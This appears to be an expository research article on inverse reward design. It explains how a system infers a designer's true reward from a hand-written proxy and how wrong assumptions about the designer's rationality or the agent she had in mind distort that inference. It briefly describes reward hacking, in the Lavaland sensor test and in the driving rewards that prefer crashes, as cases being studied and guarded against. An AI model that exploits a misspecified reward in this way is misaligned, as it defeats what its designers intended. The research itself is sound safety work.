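# Misspecified designer models in reward inference from proxy rewards

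## How a hand-written reward can be read as evidence of intent

A reward function assigns a number to what an artificial agent does, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total. People usually write these functions by hand, both for robots that plan their movements and for programs that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and they often leave out something they care about. Inverse reward design addresses this by treating the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted and computing a probability for each reward the designer might have meant. The computation needs a model of the designer, because a reward from a careful designer who tested it in many settings supports different conclusions from the same reward written in a hurry and tried once. If that model is wrong, the result can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

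### Features and weights

Most hand-written rewards have a simple form. The designer chooses some features, which are measured properties of a state or of a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions an agent passes through), and attaches a weight to each. The reward of a trajectory ξ is then

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

where φ(ξ) lists the feature totals along the trajectory and w lists the weights. For a car journey, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest features such as trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars. The simulated car of He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, has six: deviation from a goal speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other vehicles, closeness to obstacles, and straying outside the fence. The form is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature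 can itself be a complicated function of the state.

Weighted sums remain common now that language models write many rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model proposes reward code, trains an agent on it and revises the code. Most of the resulting functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. (The abbreviation IRD in that work stands for iterative reward design, which is a different thing from inverse reward design.)

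Getting the weights right is hard even for specialists. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid where it had to keep itself fed and could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of the 30, 53% wrote a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best behaviour under it departed significantly from what they intended.

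A reward can also pass every test its designer gives it and still be wrong. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a designer, Alice, who is building a flight-shopping assistant. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She begins with a weight of −1 per dollar, sees the assistant pick a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a weight of −5 per stop. The assistant now picks the $7 nonstop flight, the best on offer, and Alice considers the job done. She has forgotten overnight flights, and nothing in her test reminded her of them. On the next set of flights, the assistant buys a cheap overnight ticket that she would have rejected.

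### From a written reward to a probability over true rewards

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from cases like Alice's. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants and which the system never observes, from the proxy reward, which she wrote. Their central assumption is that the more true reward a proxy's resulting behaviour earns in the training environment, meaning the setting she had in mind or tested in, the more likely she is to write that proxy. Performance elsewhere did not influence her choice, so the proxy gives no direct evidence about performance there.

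The derivation takes four steps. Write w for a candidate set of true weights and w̃ for the weights of the proxy.

The first step is to work out what an agent that receives w̃ would do in the training environment and average its feature totals. The result, φ(w̃), might be ten steps taken and two patches of grass crossed.

The second step is to score that behaviour by the candidate true reward. The score, w · φ(w̃), depends on the proxy's weights only through the behaviour they produce.

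Third, assume that the designer tends to choose proxies with high scores, though not infallibly:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · φ(w̃′))

and the sum runs over every proxy w̃′ that she could have written. (With a continuous range of proxies the sum becomes an integral.) The number β says how reliable she is. Between two proxies whose true scores differ by one unit, the odds favour the better one by a factor of e^β.

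Fourth, apply Bayes' rule. With P(w) for the probability of w before the system sees the proxy,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over true rewards.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) involves two normalising sums that are easy to confuse. One runs over true rewards and makes the posterior add up to one. It is the same for every candidate true reward w, so the "∝" sign can absorb it. The other, Z(w), is an integral over proxies, and it has to stay because it varies with w. One NIPS referee mistook Z(w) for the first sum and suspected a fundamental confusion in the paper until the researchers clarified the point. Z(w) measures how well the designer could have done with all her options if w were what she wanted. Without it, a w that gave a high score to every possible behaviour would gain probability from any proxy, even a bad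 one. Dividing by Z(w) removes that advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this by showing that adding a constant to the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged.

Calculating Z(w) also takes most of the computing time, since each term requires planning what the agent would do with that proxy. The 2017 paper offers two shortcuts. One sums over a limited sample of proxies. The other sums over all possible trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The system works out how an agent would behave under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from those demonstrations. This connection matters for the evidence because researchers have studied false models of people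 mostly with demonstrations. The two problems still differ, because a designer chooses among rewards rather than behaviours, and many rewards can produce the same behaviour.

### Where the five assumptions enter

The system observes only the proxy. Everything else in the formula it has to assume.

When the rationality parameter β is 0, the designer writes proxies at random and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows without limit, she always writes one of the best proxies. Because β multiplies the true score, doubling every weight in w has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β, so the size of β is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Doubling the weights would not change the behaviour of an agent that maximises a known reward, but it does change the inference.

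The next component is the agent model, which turns a proxy into the behaviour φ(w̃). It should represent how the designer expects the agent to behave, since that expectation guided her choice of proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she expects a slightly noisy agent, which takes a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of the trajectory's proxy reward. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same likelihood but assume an agent that plans perfectly. The two versions can assign different feature totals to the same proxy and so lead to different conclusions.

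The training environment also enters through φ(w̃), because the same proxy may produce different behaviour on different maps. The environment determines which weights the proxy can be evidence about. Suppose that every behaviour the agent could produce in the training environment has the same total c for some feature k. The factor exp(β w_k c) then appears in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so it cancels. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the proxy does not change the probabilities the prior gave that weight. This is why the number Alice wrote beside overnight flights is uninformative if that feature never made a difference where she tested.

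The choice set contains the proxies the designer could have picked, and the sum in Z(w) runs over it. A proxy is evidence only by comparison with the ones she passed over. If she had no alternative, the fraction equals one for every w and the system learns nothing from her choice.

The last elements are the features φ and the hypothesis space, the set of true rewards with nonzero prior probability. A reward with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the designer writes, and the hypothesis space excludes any concern that no combination of the features can express. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the hypothesis space need not match the choice set. In one of their experiments, the simulated designer answers only questions about linear rewards, while the system infers a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms.

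### A map with one lava cell

The calculation can be illustrated with an agent that has to reach a target on a small map. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes 6 steps and avoids the lava. The reward is −0.25 per step plus w for each lava cell crossed. Before receiving any proxy reward, the system assigns probability 1/3 to each of w = −2, 0 and +2. The true value of w is −2.

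The designer can write one of two proxies, both of which penalise each step by 0.25. The first gives lava cells a weight of zero, so the agent takes the direct route. The second also penalises lava, so the agent takes the detour.

Suppose first that the designer's test map had no lava. Either proxy makes the agent walk the same shortest path, so the two have the same true score under every value of w. Each proxy therefore has likelihood ½ whether w is −2, 0 or +2, regardless of β. The posterior equals the prior, which is one third for each value of w. A system that reasons this way is right to learn nothing about lava from a proxy that omits it.

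Now suppose that her test map was the lava map itself. The direct route scores −1 + w and the detour scores −1.5, so the probability that she writes the penalising proxy is

P(penalising | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(w + 0.5))).

With β = 1, this gives a probability of writing the penalising proxy of 0.82 if w = −2, 0.38 if w = 0 and 0.08 if w = +2. After she writes it, the posterior probabilities of the three values are about 64%, 30% and 6%. The proxy is informative here because she had a reason to care which one she wrote.

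### Acting on the posterior

Inference gives the agent only probabilities, and the agent still has to choose a route. In the example of the designer whose map had no lava, each value of w has probability one third.

| Lava weight w | Direct route (4 steps, 1 lava cell) | Detour (6 steps, no lava) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (true) | −3 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| +2 | +1 | −1.5 |
| Average | −1 | −1.5 |
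| Worst case | −3 | −1.5 |

The obvious rule is to maximise the average reward. The average lava weight is zero, so the direct route scores −1 and the detour −1.5, and the agent walks through the lava. Its true reward is −3, 1.5 less than the detour would have earned. The agent was properly uncertain about lava but behaved exactly as if it had taken the proxy's omission of lava literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when rewards are uncertain, maximising the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean reward, so the uncertainty does not affect the decision. Ratner and colleagues plan with the mean for simplicity and acknowledge that this disregards the uncertainty.

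Risk-averse planning chooses the route with the best worst case across the true rewards that are still plausible under the posterior. In the table, the worst case is −1.5 for the detour and −3 for the direct route, so the agent takes the detour. The 2017 paper implements this by drawing a sample of weights from the posterior and taking the worst of the sample. The researchers tried using a single worst weight vector for the whole trajectory and, alternatively, a new worst case at each step. The second method was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because their sampling is approximate, and the step-by-step version only needs some sample to be pessimistic about each kind of terrain, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs one sample that is pessimistic about all of them at once.

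Unlike a ranking by averages, a ranking by worst cases depends on where zero is set. The figures above count from no steps and no lava. If we count from the direct route instead, that route scores 0 and the detour scores +1.5, −0.5 or −2.5, depending on w. The detour's worst case is then −2.5, so the cautious planner walks into the lava, even though the preferences haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several reference points. Measuring against the average features of the training environment worked best in their tests, which they attributed to the similarity of their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For the lava map, the natural reference is the starting state, which is the one used for the worst cases of −3 and −1.5.

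Caution can also reduce reward. If lava had been worth +2, the detour would have forgone 2.5 units of reward. The researchers acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava.

### The Lavaland experiments

The 2017 paper tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. Test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiment compared an agent that took the proxy literally with agents that inferred a posterior from it, using one of the two shortcuts for Z(w), and then planned risk-aversely. The measure was the share of runs in which the agent entered a lava cell.

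Two versions of the test gave the agent ready-made indicators for terrain. In the first, one indicator marked lava, which never appeared in training. The proxy's weight on that indicator was therefore arbitrary, and the literal agent could walk into lava. The second version imitated reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a measure that no longer tracks what it was meant to track. Two sensors reported the terrain and always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as target and the other read it as grass. The literal agent might head for these cells when they were closer than the real target. The training maps did not show which sensor the designer cared about, so the inferring agent preferred a target on which both agreed.

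In both versions, the inferring agents entered lava less often than the literal agent, and the researchers describe this avoidance as reliable in these simple problems. The paper also reports a harder variant in which no feature marks lava.

The experiments did not test the designer model's assumption of near-optimal choice, because they had no designer. In the two versions with terrain indicators, the researchers drew the proxy uniformly at random, as a person with β = 0 would. The first version could still succeed because of the cancellation described earlier. No training trajectory touched lava, so no proxy could provide information about the lava weight at any value of β, and the risk-averse planner avoided lava because its weight was uncertain. The result depended on a correct description of the training environment, which the system had by construction. A NIPS reviewer called the test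 problems toys, suitable as illustrations, and asked for a case in which a human supplies the reward.

Ratner and colleagues came closer to that. They asked 30 people, recruited online, to use sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps, either with a separate reward for each map or with one reward for all five. They then used the likelihood above to merge the separate rewards. Across this study and another with a seven-jointed robot arm, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and lost 69.8% less reward on unseen test environments, measured by a ground-truth reward that the experimenters had fixed. That is good evidence that the inference is useful with real people. But participants in the grid study were shown the desired trajectory and only had to reproduce it, so they had little chance to forget something they wanted. The gain also comes partly from the inference and partly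 from the easier task of designing for one environment at a time.

He and Dragan had 14 robotics experts design rewards for their own preferred driving style over several rounds. The system treated each proxy as evidence only about the environments tested so far. When the system picked the next test environment to learn the most about the true reward, the resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the track, than when it picked environments at random or by difficulty. He and Dragan could not check the posterior because they had no ground truth to compare it against. Mindermann and colleagues simulated their designers from the same likelihood that the system used for inference, so the designer model was true by definition in their test.

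### A wrong proxy and a wrong designer model

The silent proxy is wrong on the lava map, where an agent that took it literally would lose 1.5 units of true reward. Inverse reward design is meant for such cases. It does not assume that the proxy is correct outside the training environment, so the error does not invalidate the inference, and a cautious planner takes the detour.

The method also allows for a second kind of bad proxy, one that results from a simple slip. A designer with w = −2 who tests on the lava map should write the penalising proxy, but with β = 1 the model still assigns an 18% probability to her writing the silent one. Because such a slip is unlikely, the system gives that explanation less weight.

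A system with the wrong designer model can mistake an oversight for a decision. Suppose the designer's map had no lava, but the system believes it did. The system then infers that she left lava out of the reward on purpose, and the posterior shifts towards lava being harmless or even desirable, although neither the proxy nor the designer has changed. Drawing more samples from the posterior or computing Z(w) exactly would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong posterior, since the mistake is in the likelihood. Risk-averse planning is not a dependable safeguard either, because it protects only against rewards that are still plausible under the posterior, and a false designer model can make the true reward implausible.

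The designer model is misspecified when no setting of its free parameters describes the designer accurately, or when something it holds fixed, such as the training environment, is wrong. An unknown β does not make the model misspecified if some value of β describes her well, since the system can in principle estimate it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They call their likelihood "one relatively simple error model for the designer", note that it makes implicit assumptions such as independent errors, and leave systematic bias and studies with human subjects to future work. Independence matters most when a designer supplies several proxies. Ratner and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of the separate rewards, which is valid if each reward depends only on the true reward and its own map. If a designer has the same misconception on all five maps, multiplying the likelihoods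 treats one mistake as five independent pieces of evidence.

The study by Booth and colleagues suggests that such shared misconceptions are common. Their experts typically judged how good each action was in each state in isolation, whereas a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. This mismatch contributed to the faulty rewards. The researchers regard their findings as support for inverse reward design, because experts write rewards that are better read as observations than as specifications. The findings also count against the assumption that errors are independent, since many of the experts erred in the same direction for the same reason.

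## Assuming the designer was nearly optimal

In the designer model with rationality parameter β, the probability of a mistake depends only on how much it reduces true reward in the training environment. Forgetting lava and setting the grass penalty a little too low are equally likely if they reduce true reward by the same amount. The model also treats the designer's errors on different maps as independent. Real designers can violate either assumption, and choosing a different β corrects only some of the resulting errors.

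### β as a count of pretended demonstrations

The formula behind the trajectory shortcut shows why β acts there as a number of demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the posterior as

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · [exp(w · φ(w̃)) / Σ exp(w · φ(ξ))]^β

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ in the training environment. The bracket is the likelihood of one demonstration by a noisy demonstrator whose own rationality is 1. Raising it to the power β is what Bayes' rule would do with β independent demonstrations of the same behaviour. A system that assumes β = 10 therefore treats one hand-written reward as ten demonstrations, all alike. (β need not be a whole number. At β = 0.5 the reward counts for half a demonstration.)

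The system can't tell from the designer's single reward whether to give it the weight of ten demonstrations or of half a demonstration. The right weight depends on how she worked, which the system has to learn some other way or assume.

### Forgetting lava on a map that has lava

Suppose that the designer with a true lava weight of −2 did test on the lava map and still forgot to penalise lava. She writes the silent proxy and gets an agent that earns 1.5 less, by her own standards, than the penalising proxy would have earned her. The system knows that she tested there, so its only error is to expect a competent choice. The probability it gives to what she did is

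P(silent | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w + 0.5))).

The table below shows how the posterior depends on β when the three lava weights have equal prior probabilities. The last column gives the chance that the true weight is among 20 samples that a risk-averse planner draws from the posterior. The planner then plans for the worst of those samples.

| β | w = −2 (true) | w = 0 | w = +2 | Truth among 20 samples |
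|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.00000015 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0003% |

The silent proxy is evidence against the truth at every positive β. If lava is worth −2, its true value, the silent proxy is the worse of the designer's two options, so its likelihood is below one half. If lava is worth 0 or +2, the silent proxy is the better option and its likelihood is above one half. Observing it therefore lowers the probability of −2 relative to both alternatives, and β only controls by how much. The proxy would favour the truth only if β were negative, which would describe a designer who prefers bad proxies.

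Reducing the error with a lower β still makes a large difference to a cautious planner. At β = 0.5 the planner's sample almost certainly includes the true weight and it takes the detour, whereas at β = 10 the sample almost certainly omits that weight and the planner walks into the lava. A planner that maximises the average reward does not benefit from a lower β, because the average lava weight never falls below zero and the planner takes the direct route in every row.

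With more than two proxies, a suboptimal choice can count for or against the true reward, depending on β. A proxy that is second best out of a hundred is far above average, so choosing it can count in favour of the true reward at a low β and become evidence against it only as β grows. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that after any suboptimal choice the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the true reward that the person gave up. The likelihood therefore always approaches zero as β grows. On the lava map the loss is 1.5, so at β = 10 the bound is about 3 in 10 million.

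The shortcut with pretended demonstrations leaves about as little probability on the truth as the exact formula does, but at β = 10 it divides the rest differently. It gives 98% to w = +2 and 2% to w = 0, while the exact formula gives half to each. Under the exact formula, a nearly perfect designer's choice of the silent proxy shows only that it was the better of the two proxies. The shortcut treats that choice as if ten noisy demonstrators had all crossed the lava, which suggests that the demonstrators like lava.

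### Random slips, repeated mistakes and stopping early

A system should draw different conclusions from the silent proxy depending on how the mistake came about, which it can infer from several proxies but not from one. Suppose the designer writes a separate reward for each of five maps like this one.

If her errors are random and β = 1 describes her correctly, she forgets lava on about one map in five. After four proxies that penalise lava and one that doesn't, the posterior probability of the true weight is 87%. Even a system that wrongly assumes β = 10 gives it 99%, because four of the five choices are improbable if lava is harmless and only one is improbable if lava is harmful. Assuming the wrong amount of random error is therefore most dangerous when the system has only one proxy.

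If the designer forgets lava every time, the extra maps make the inference worse. At β = 1, the probability of the true reward falls from 11% after one proxy that omits lava to 0.03% after five. The arithmetic is the same as for one proxy with five pretended demonstrations. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the probability after five proxies to about 9%, close to the 11% after one. But the lower β also gives less weight to whatever she got right on the five maps, such as her penalty for grass.

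Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe the same fault in models of human action. If a person walks to work by a longer route than necessary four days in a row, a model that treats departures from the optimum as independent still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. In their alternative, people choose whole policies (rules for what to do in every situation), so observing a detour once makes it more probable later. This model predicted real players in a cooperative cooking game far better than the standard model did. They tested it on actions with a known reward and hope, but do not show, that it will help infer unknown rewards. In a similar model for written rewards, a designer would tend to leave out the same kinds of things across her proxies.

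A designer may also have no blind spot but stop early. Suppose that she tries the simplest proxy first and keeps it if the agent reaches the target. She then writes the proxy that omits lava whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care, so the correct posterior for lava is the prior, one third for each weight. The formula instead assumes that her probability of choosing a proxy rises smoothly with the true reward it produces. With β = 2, it treats the gap between "good enough" and "best" as evidence about lava and gives the true weight a probability of 2.7%. Setting β to 0 would give the right posterior for lava, but it would also discard the evidence that she would have rejected an agent that never reached the target.

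### What driving rewards show about real designers

The fullest record of the reward functions expert designers write comes from self-driving research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving, 10 of them in detail. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward and task, so they studied these mostly by writing to the researchers.

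Nine of the 10 gave enough information to compare a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of those nine rewards gave the crash the higher total.

A finer test asked how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Suppose, as an illustration, that a reward gives 100 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash halfway. Driving then breaks even with parking when one trip in three succeeds, because ⅓ × 100 = ⅔ × 50. On a 10 km route that amounts to one collision for every 10 km driven. Knox and colleagues calculated this figure for the nine rewards and compared it with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One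 of the nine came from a racing video game, which they say nobody should hold to real-world standards.)

The direction of these errors counts against the random-error model. Designers who missed the right collision penalty at random would sometimes set it too high, but all nine set it too low. Knox and colleagues discuss an argument that may explain this: a heavy penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move, which would give every designer a reason to lower it. A system that did not model this concern would infer that designers in general care little about collisions.

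Thirteen of the 19 rewards also contained terms that encourage a way of driving rather than a result, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, or always steering straight. A system that treats the steering term as a considered trade-off will infer that the designer values steering straight for its own sake. The omissions and crude terms still seem to occur. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which sorts driving objectives into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, finds that researchers often formulate them inadequately and ignore the driving context.

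Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had chosen a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or features by trial and error, stopping once the agent learned a policy they considered good enough. The specialists surveyed by Booth and colleagues reported much the same process.

The audit is weaker evidence about β, which describes how well a designer chooses for her training environment, because the crash test compares two hypothetical trajectories. A reward can rank a crash above parking and still produce decent driving in the simulator where its designer tuned it. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, and they suggest that designers had already caught such loopholes through trial and error. The designers may have handled the behaviour they watched competently but erred in the same direction about behaviour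 they never saw. Inverse reward design can cope with such mistakes if the behaviour the designers watched is known.

The near-optimal model was also close enough to help with rewards written by people. When participants in the grid study by Ratner and colleagues designed one reward for all five maps, passing that reward through the inference lowered its regret, again measured against the experimenters' fixed reward. This evidence covers only people who were copying a given trajectory and could make few mistakes except in tuning.

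### Tests of a wrong β

Controlled tests of a wrong β have used other kinds of human feedback. Ghosal and colleagues studied demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, where a person halts a robot partway through its plan. Their formula has the same form as the one for proxy rewards but sums over a different set of options, so the same mechanism applies to proxy rewards, though the effects may differ in size.

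The experiments took place on a 10-by-10 grid with four colours of tile, each with its own reward. A simulated person gave feedback five times, and the system inferred the reward by assuming β = 1, using the person's real β, or using an estimate of β from an earlier calibration phase, in which the person pursued four rewards that the system already knew. Regret was scaled so that 0 means matching an agent that knows the true reward and 1 means matching a random agent. When the simulated person was very noisy, assuming β = 1 did much worse than estimating β, and using the estimate did about as well as using the real value. When the person was more reliable than the system assumed, the wrong assumption increased regret only slightly.

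Because of this asymmetry, Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low β, but part of their theoretical support does not hold in general. They state that if a person chooses optimally, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any assumed β, but their proof leaves out the normalising sum. The lava map gives a counterexample. A designer with a true lava weight of 0 should write the silent proxy, yet at β = 1 that proxy's likelihood is 0.62 under her true weight and 0.92 under a weight of +2. The experiments support the advice better than the theorem does, but when the system assumed too low a β, the inferred weights were further from the true ones, even though regret hardly changed. Similarly, weights of 0 and +2 give the same route on the lava map, but they would give different routes on a map where lava lay off the shortest path.

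Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, whose behaviour no positive β describes. Estimating β helped with myopia, in which a person undervalues later rewards, and with a bias towards intense moments. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 when the system assumed β = 1, 0.11 with an estimated β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Estimating β did not help with optimism, in which a person overrates the chance of good outcomes. In the failures they examined, the biased behaviour fitted every candidate reward about equally well, so no β could identify the true one. This happened even at an extreme level of myopia where the noisy model fitted the behaviour closely, so a close fit does not prove that the inferred reward is right.

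A study with seven real users gave a similar result. They steered through the grid at six steps a second, and the agent kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. Estimating β improved inference from these demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons, which the users could answer at their own pace and mostly got right. A person's β thus depends on the task, so a value measured on demonstrations may not apply when the same person writes a reward.

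Calibrating β for reward designers would also be difficult because the procedure gives a person a known reward and observes how well she pursues it. Giving a designer a true reward that includes a lava penalty reminds her about lava, so the calibration would measure how skilfully she sets weights but not how often she forgets that something matters.

### When irrationality carries information

A low β makes the system trust people's choices less, but irrational people can be more informative than perfectly rational ones if the system models them correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with a range of biases and measured how much probability exact Bayesian inference gave to the true reward. In small random environments, every type of bias but one had some setting at which the biased demonstrator revealed more about the reward than a perfectly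 rational one.

In their driving example, a simulated driver has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two cars in much the same way under all four, so her behaviour provides almost no information about which one she has (0.004 out of a possible 1.386). If she plans only three steps ahead, a strong liking for speed makes her swerve off the road to overtake, and the information rises to 0.696.

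The same thing can happen with written rewards. On the lava map, a perfect designer writes the proxy that omits lava whether her lava weight is 0 or +2, so we couldn't distinguish the two weights however many proxies she wrote. A designer with β = 1 mistakenly writes the proxy that penalises lava about five times as often if the weight is 0 as if it is +2, so we could infer the weight from her error rate over enough maps.

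That benefit disappears when the model of the person is wrong. When Chan and colleagues analysed the biased demonstrations as if they came from a noisily rational person with β = 10, the results were sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. In one case, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one lies beyond her planning horizon, and the system infers that she values the small one nearly as much. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or the wrong variety of short-sightedness, often still gave better results than the noisily rational model.

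These results are more pessimistic than those of Ghosal and colleagues, who found that a noisy-rational model often works adequately for biased people. Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which overstates the reliability of a strongly biased person, whereas Ghosal and colleagues got their better results by estimating it. Chan and colleagues also scored the probability assigned to the true reward, which penalises confident errors even when the resulting behaviour would be acceptable. Both studies relied on simulated biases for these findings, and it is still unknown how often real designers' biases are regular enough to model.

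### Lowering β for individual judgements

A single β for everything a person does is itself an assumption. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each judgement its own. Their work concerns preference labels, not written rewards. People mark which of two responses from a language model they prefer, and a reward model learns from the labels. A separate language model estimates the probability D that the preferred response reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

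β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

They used k = 30 and θ = 0.4 for their larger dataset. With these values, a label with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.998, and a label with D = 0.6 gets β = 0.002, so the second label has almost no influence.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. With individual values of β, it was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. The gain depended on how accurately the judging model identified each type of bias. Where its accuracy was above 85%, the method beat the fixed β by more than 80 percentage points. Where its accuracy was below 55%, the difference was at most one point.

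The fixed β values failed because they scale every label equally, so the biased majority remains three times as large as the honest minority. Individual values can give the minority more weight than the majority, so they can reverse the direction of an error that a uniformly lower β would only reduce. But they need some judgements that favour the right answer. A designer who wrote one proxy and forgot lava has supplied none, and lowering β for that proxy can at best return the system to its prior.

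## Assuming how the designer expected the agent to behave

Inverse reward design scores a proxy by the behaviour φ(w̃) that the designer expected from it, so the system has to assume what kind of agent she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define this agent model as any rule that turns a reward and an environment into a distribution over trajectories, and they assume a near-optimal planner only when they write the likelihood. But designers often write rewards for agents that plan badly or learn slowly, and a reward that makes such an agent behave well may assign value to things the designer doesn't care about.

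### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of a reward as an optimisation problem. A fitness function F scores the whole history h of an agent's life and plays the part of the true reward. The designer has a particular agent A, with whatever limitations it has, and a distribution P over environments E. Her optimal reward is

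r* = argmax_r E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r),E⟩} [F(h)]

which is the reward that leads to the highest average fitness once A has learned or planned with it. The candidates include a reward that simply pays out fitness, so r* never does worse than that one. It can do better if A is unable to maximise fitness directly.

They illustrate this with a simulated bird that hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see a worm until it stands on it. The bird plans well from a learned model of the world, but the model keeps no record of where the bird has already looked. When it was rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 when it moved at random. The best reward they found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken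 recently from its current position. With that reward, it ate 408.7 worms. The designer in this example wants only worms, but the weights look like those of someone who cares far more about novelty.

How far the best proxy departs from the true reward depends on how limited the agent is. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. With eight steps or more, rewarding only eating was enough to produce the best behaviour. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever the reward. Between these extremes, the novelty bonus helped greatly, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

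A limited agent may also need a penalty that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. In another of their experiments, the shortest way to the food led through a dark room where the bird could not tell two positions apart, so it kept entering and leaving on the same side. The best reward penalised the bird for visiting places that its model predicted badly. With this penalty, the bird walked around the room and ate more than six times as often. A system that mistook the penalty for a preference would wrongly infer that the designer wanted the bird to avoid dark rooms.

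### A bonus for a slow learner

Suppose that a designer wants an agent to reach a target quickly, so each step gives a reward of −0.25. The direct route takes 4 steps. Another route takes 6 steps and passes a beacon, which is worth nothing to her (w = 0). In the available training time, the agent never finds the direct route and wanders for 20 steps before it reaches the target. If she adds a one-off bonus of 1 for touching the beacon, it learns to reach the target by way of the beacon. The bonus improves the agent's return under her true reward from −5 to −1.5, so she is right to add it.

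The system knows the map and knows that she chose between a proxy with the bonus and one without. It gives equal prior probability to beacon weights of −2, 0 and +2. If it assumes a perfect planner, it calculates that the agent would have taken the direct route without the bonus, for a score of −1, and that the bonus diverts the agent past the beacon, for a score of −1.5 + w. The probability of her adding the bonus is then

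P(bonus | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(0.5 − w))).

On this account she made the agent walk two extra steps, which makes sense only if she likes beacons. A system with the right agent model compares −1.5 + w with −5 instead, and gets

P(bonus | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w + 3.5))).

Now the bonus is worth adding under all three weights, so its presence is only weak evidence about which weight is true. The table shows the posteriors for two values of β, the designer's assumed reliability.

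| Beacon weight w | Perfect planner, β = 1 | Perfect planner, β = 10 | Slow learner, β = 1 | Slow learner, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6% | almost 0 | 29% | 33% |
| 0 (true) | 30% | 0.7% | 35% | 33% |
| +2 | 64% | 99.3% | 36% | 33% |

The designer made no mistake here, so a high β describes her accurately. It still makes the result worse, because the more competent the system assumes she is, the higher the probability it assigns to her having wanted the beacon. Raising β does no harm when the agent model is right.

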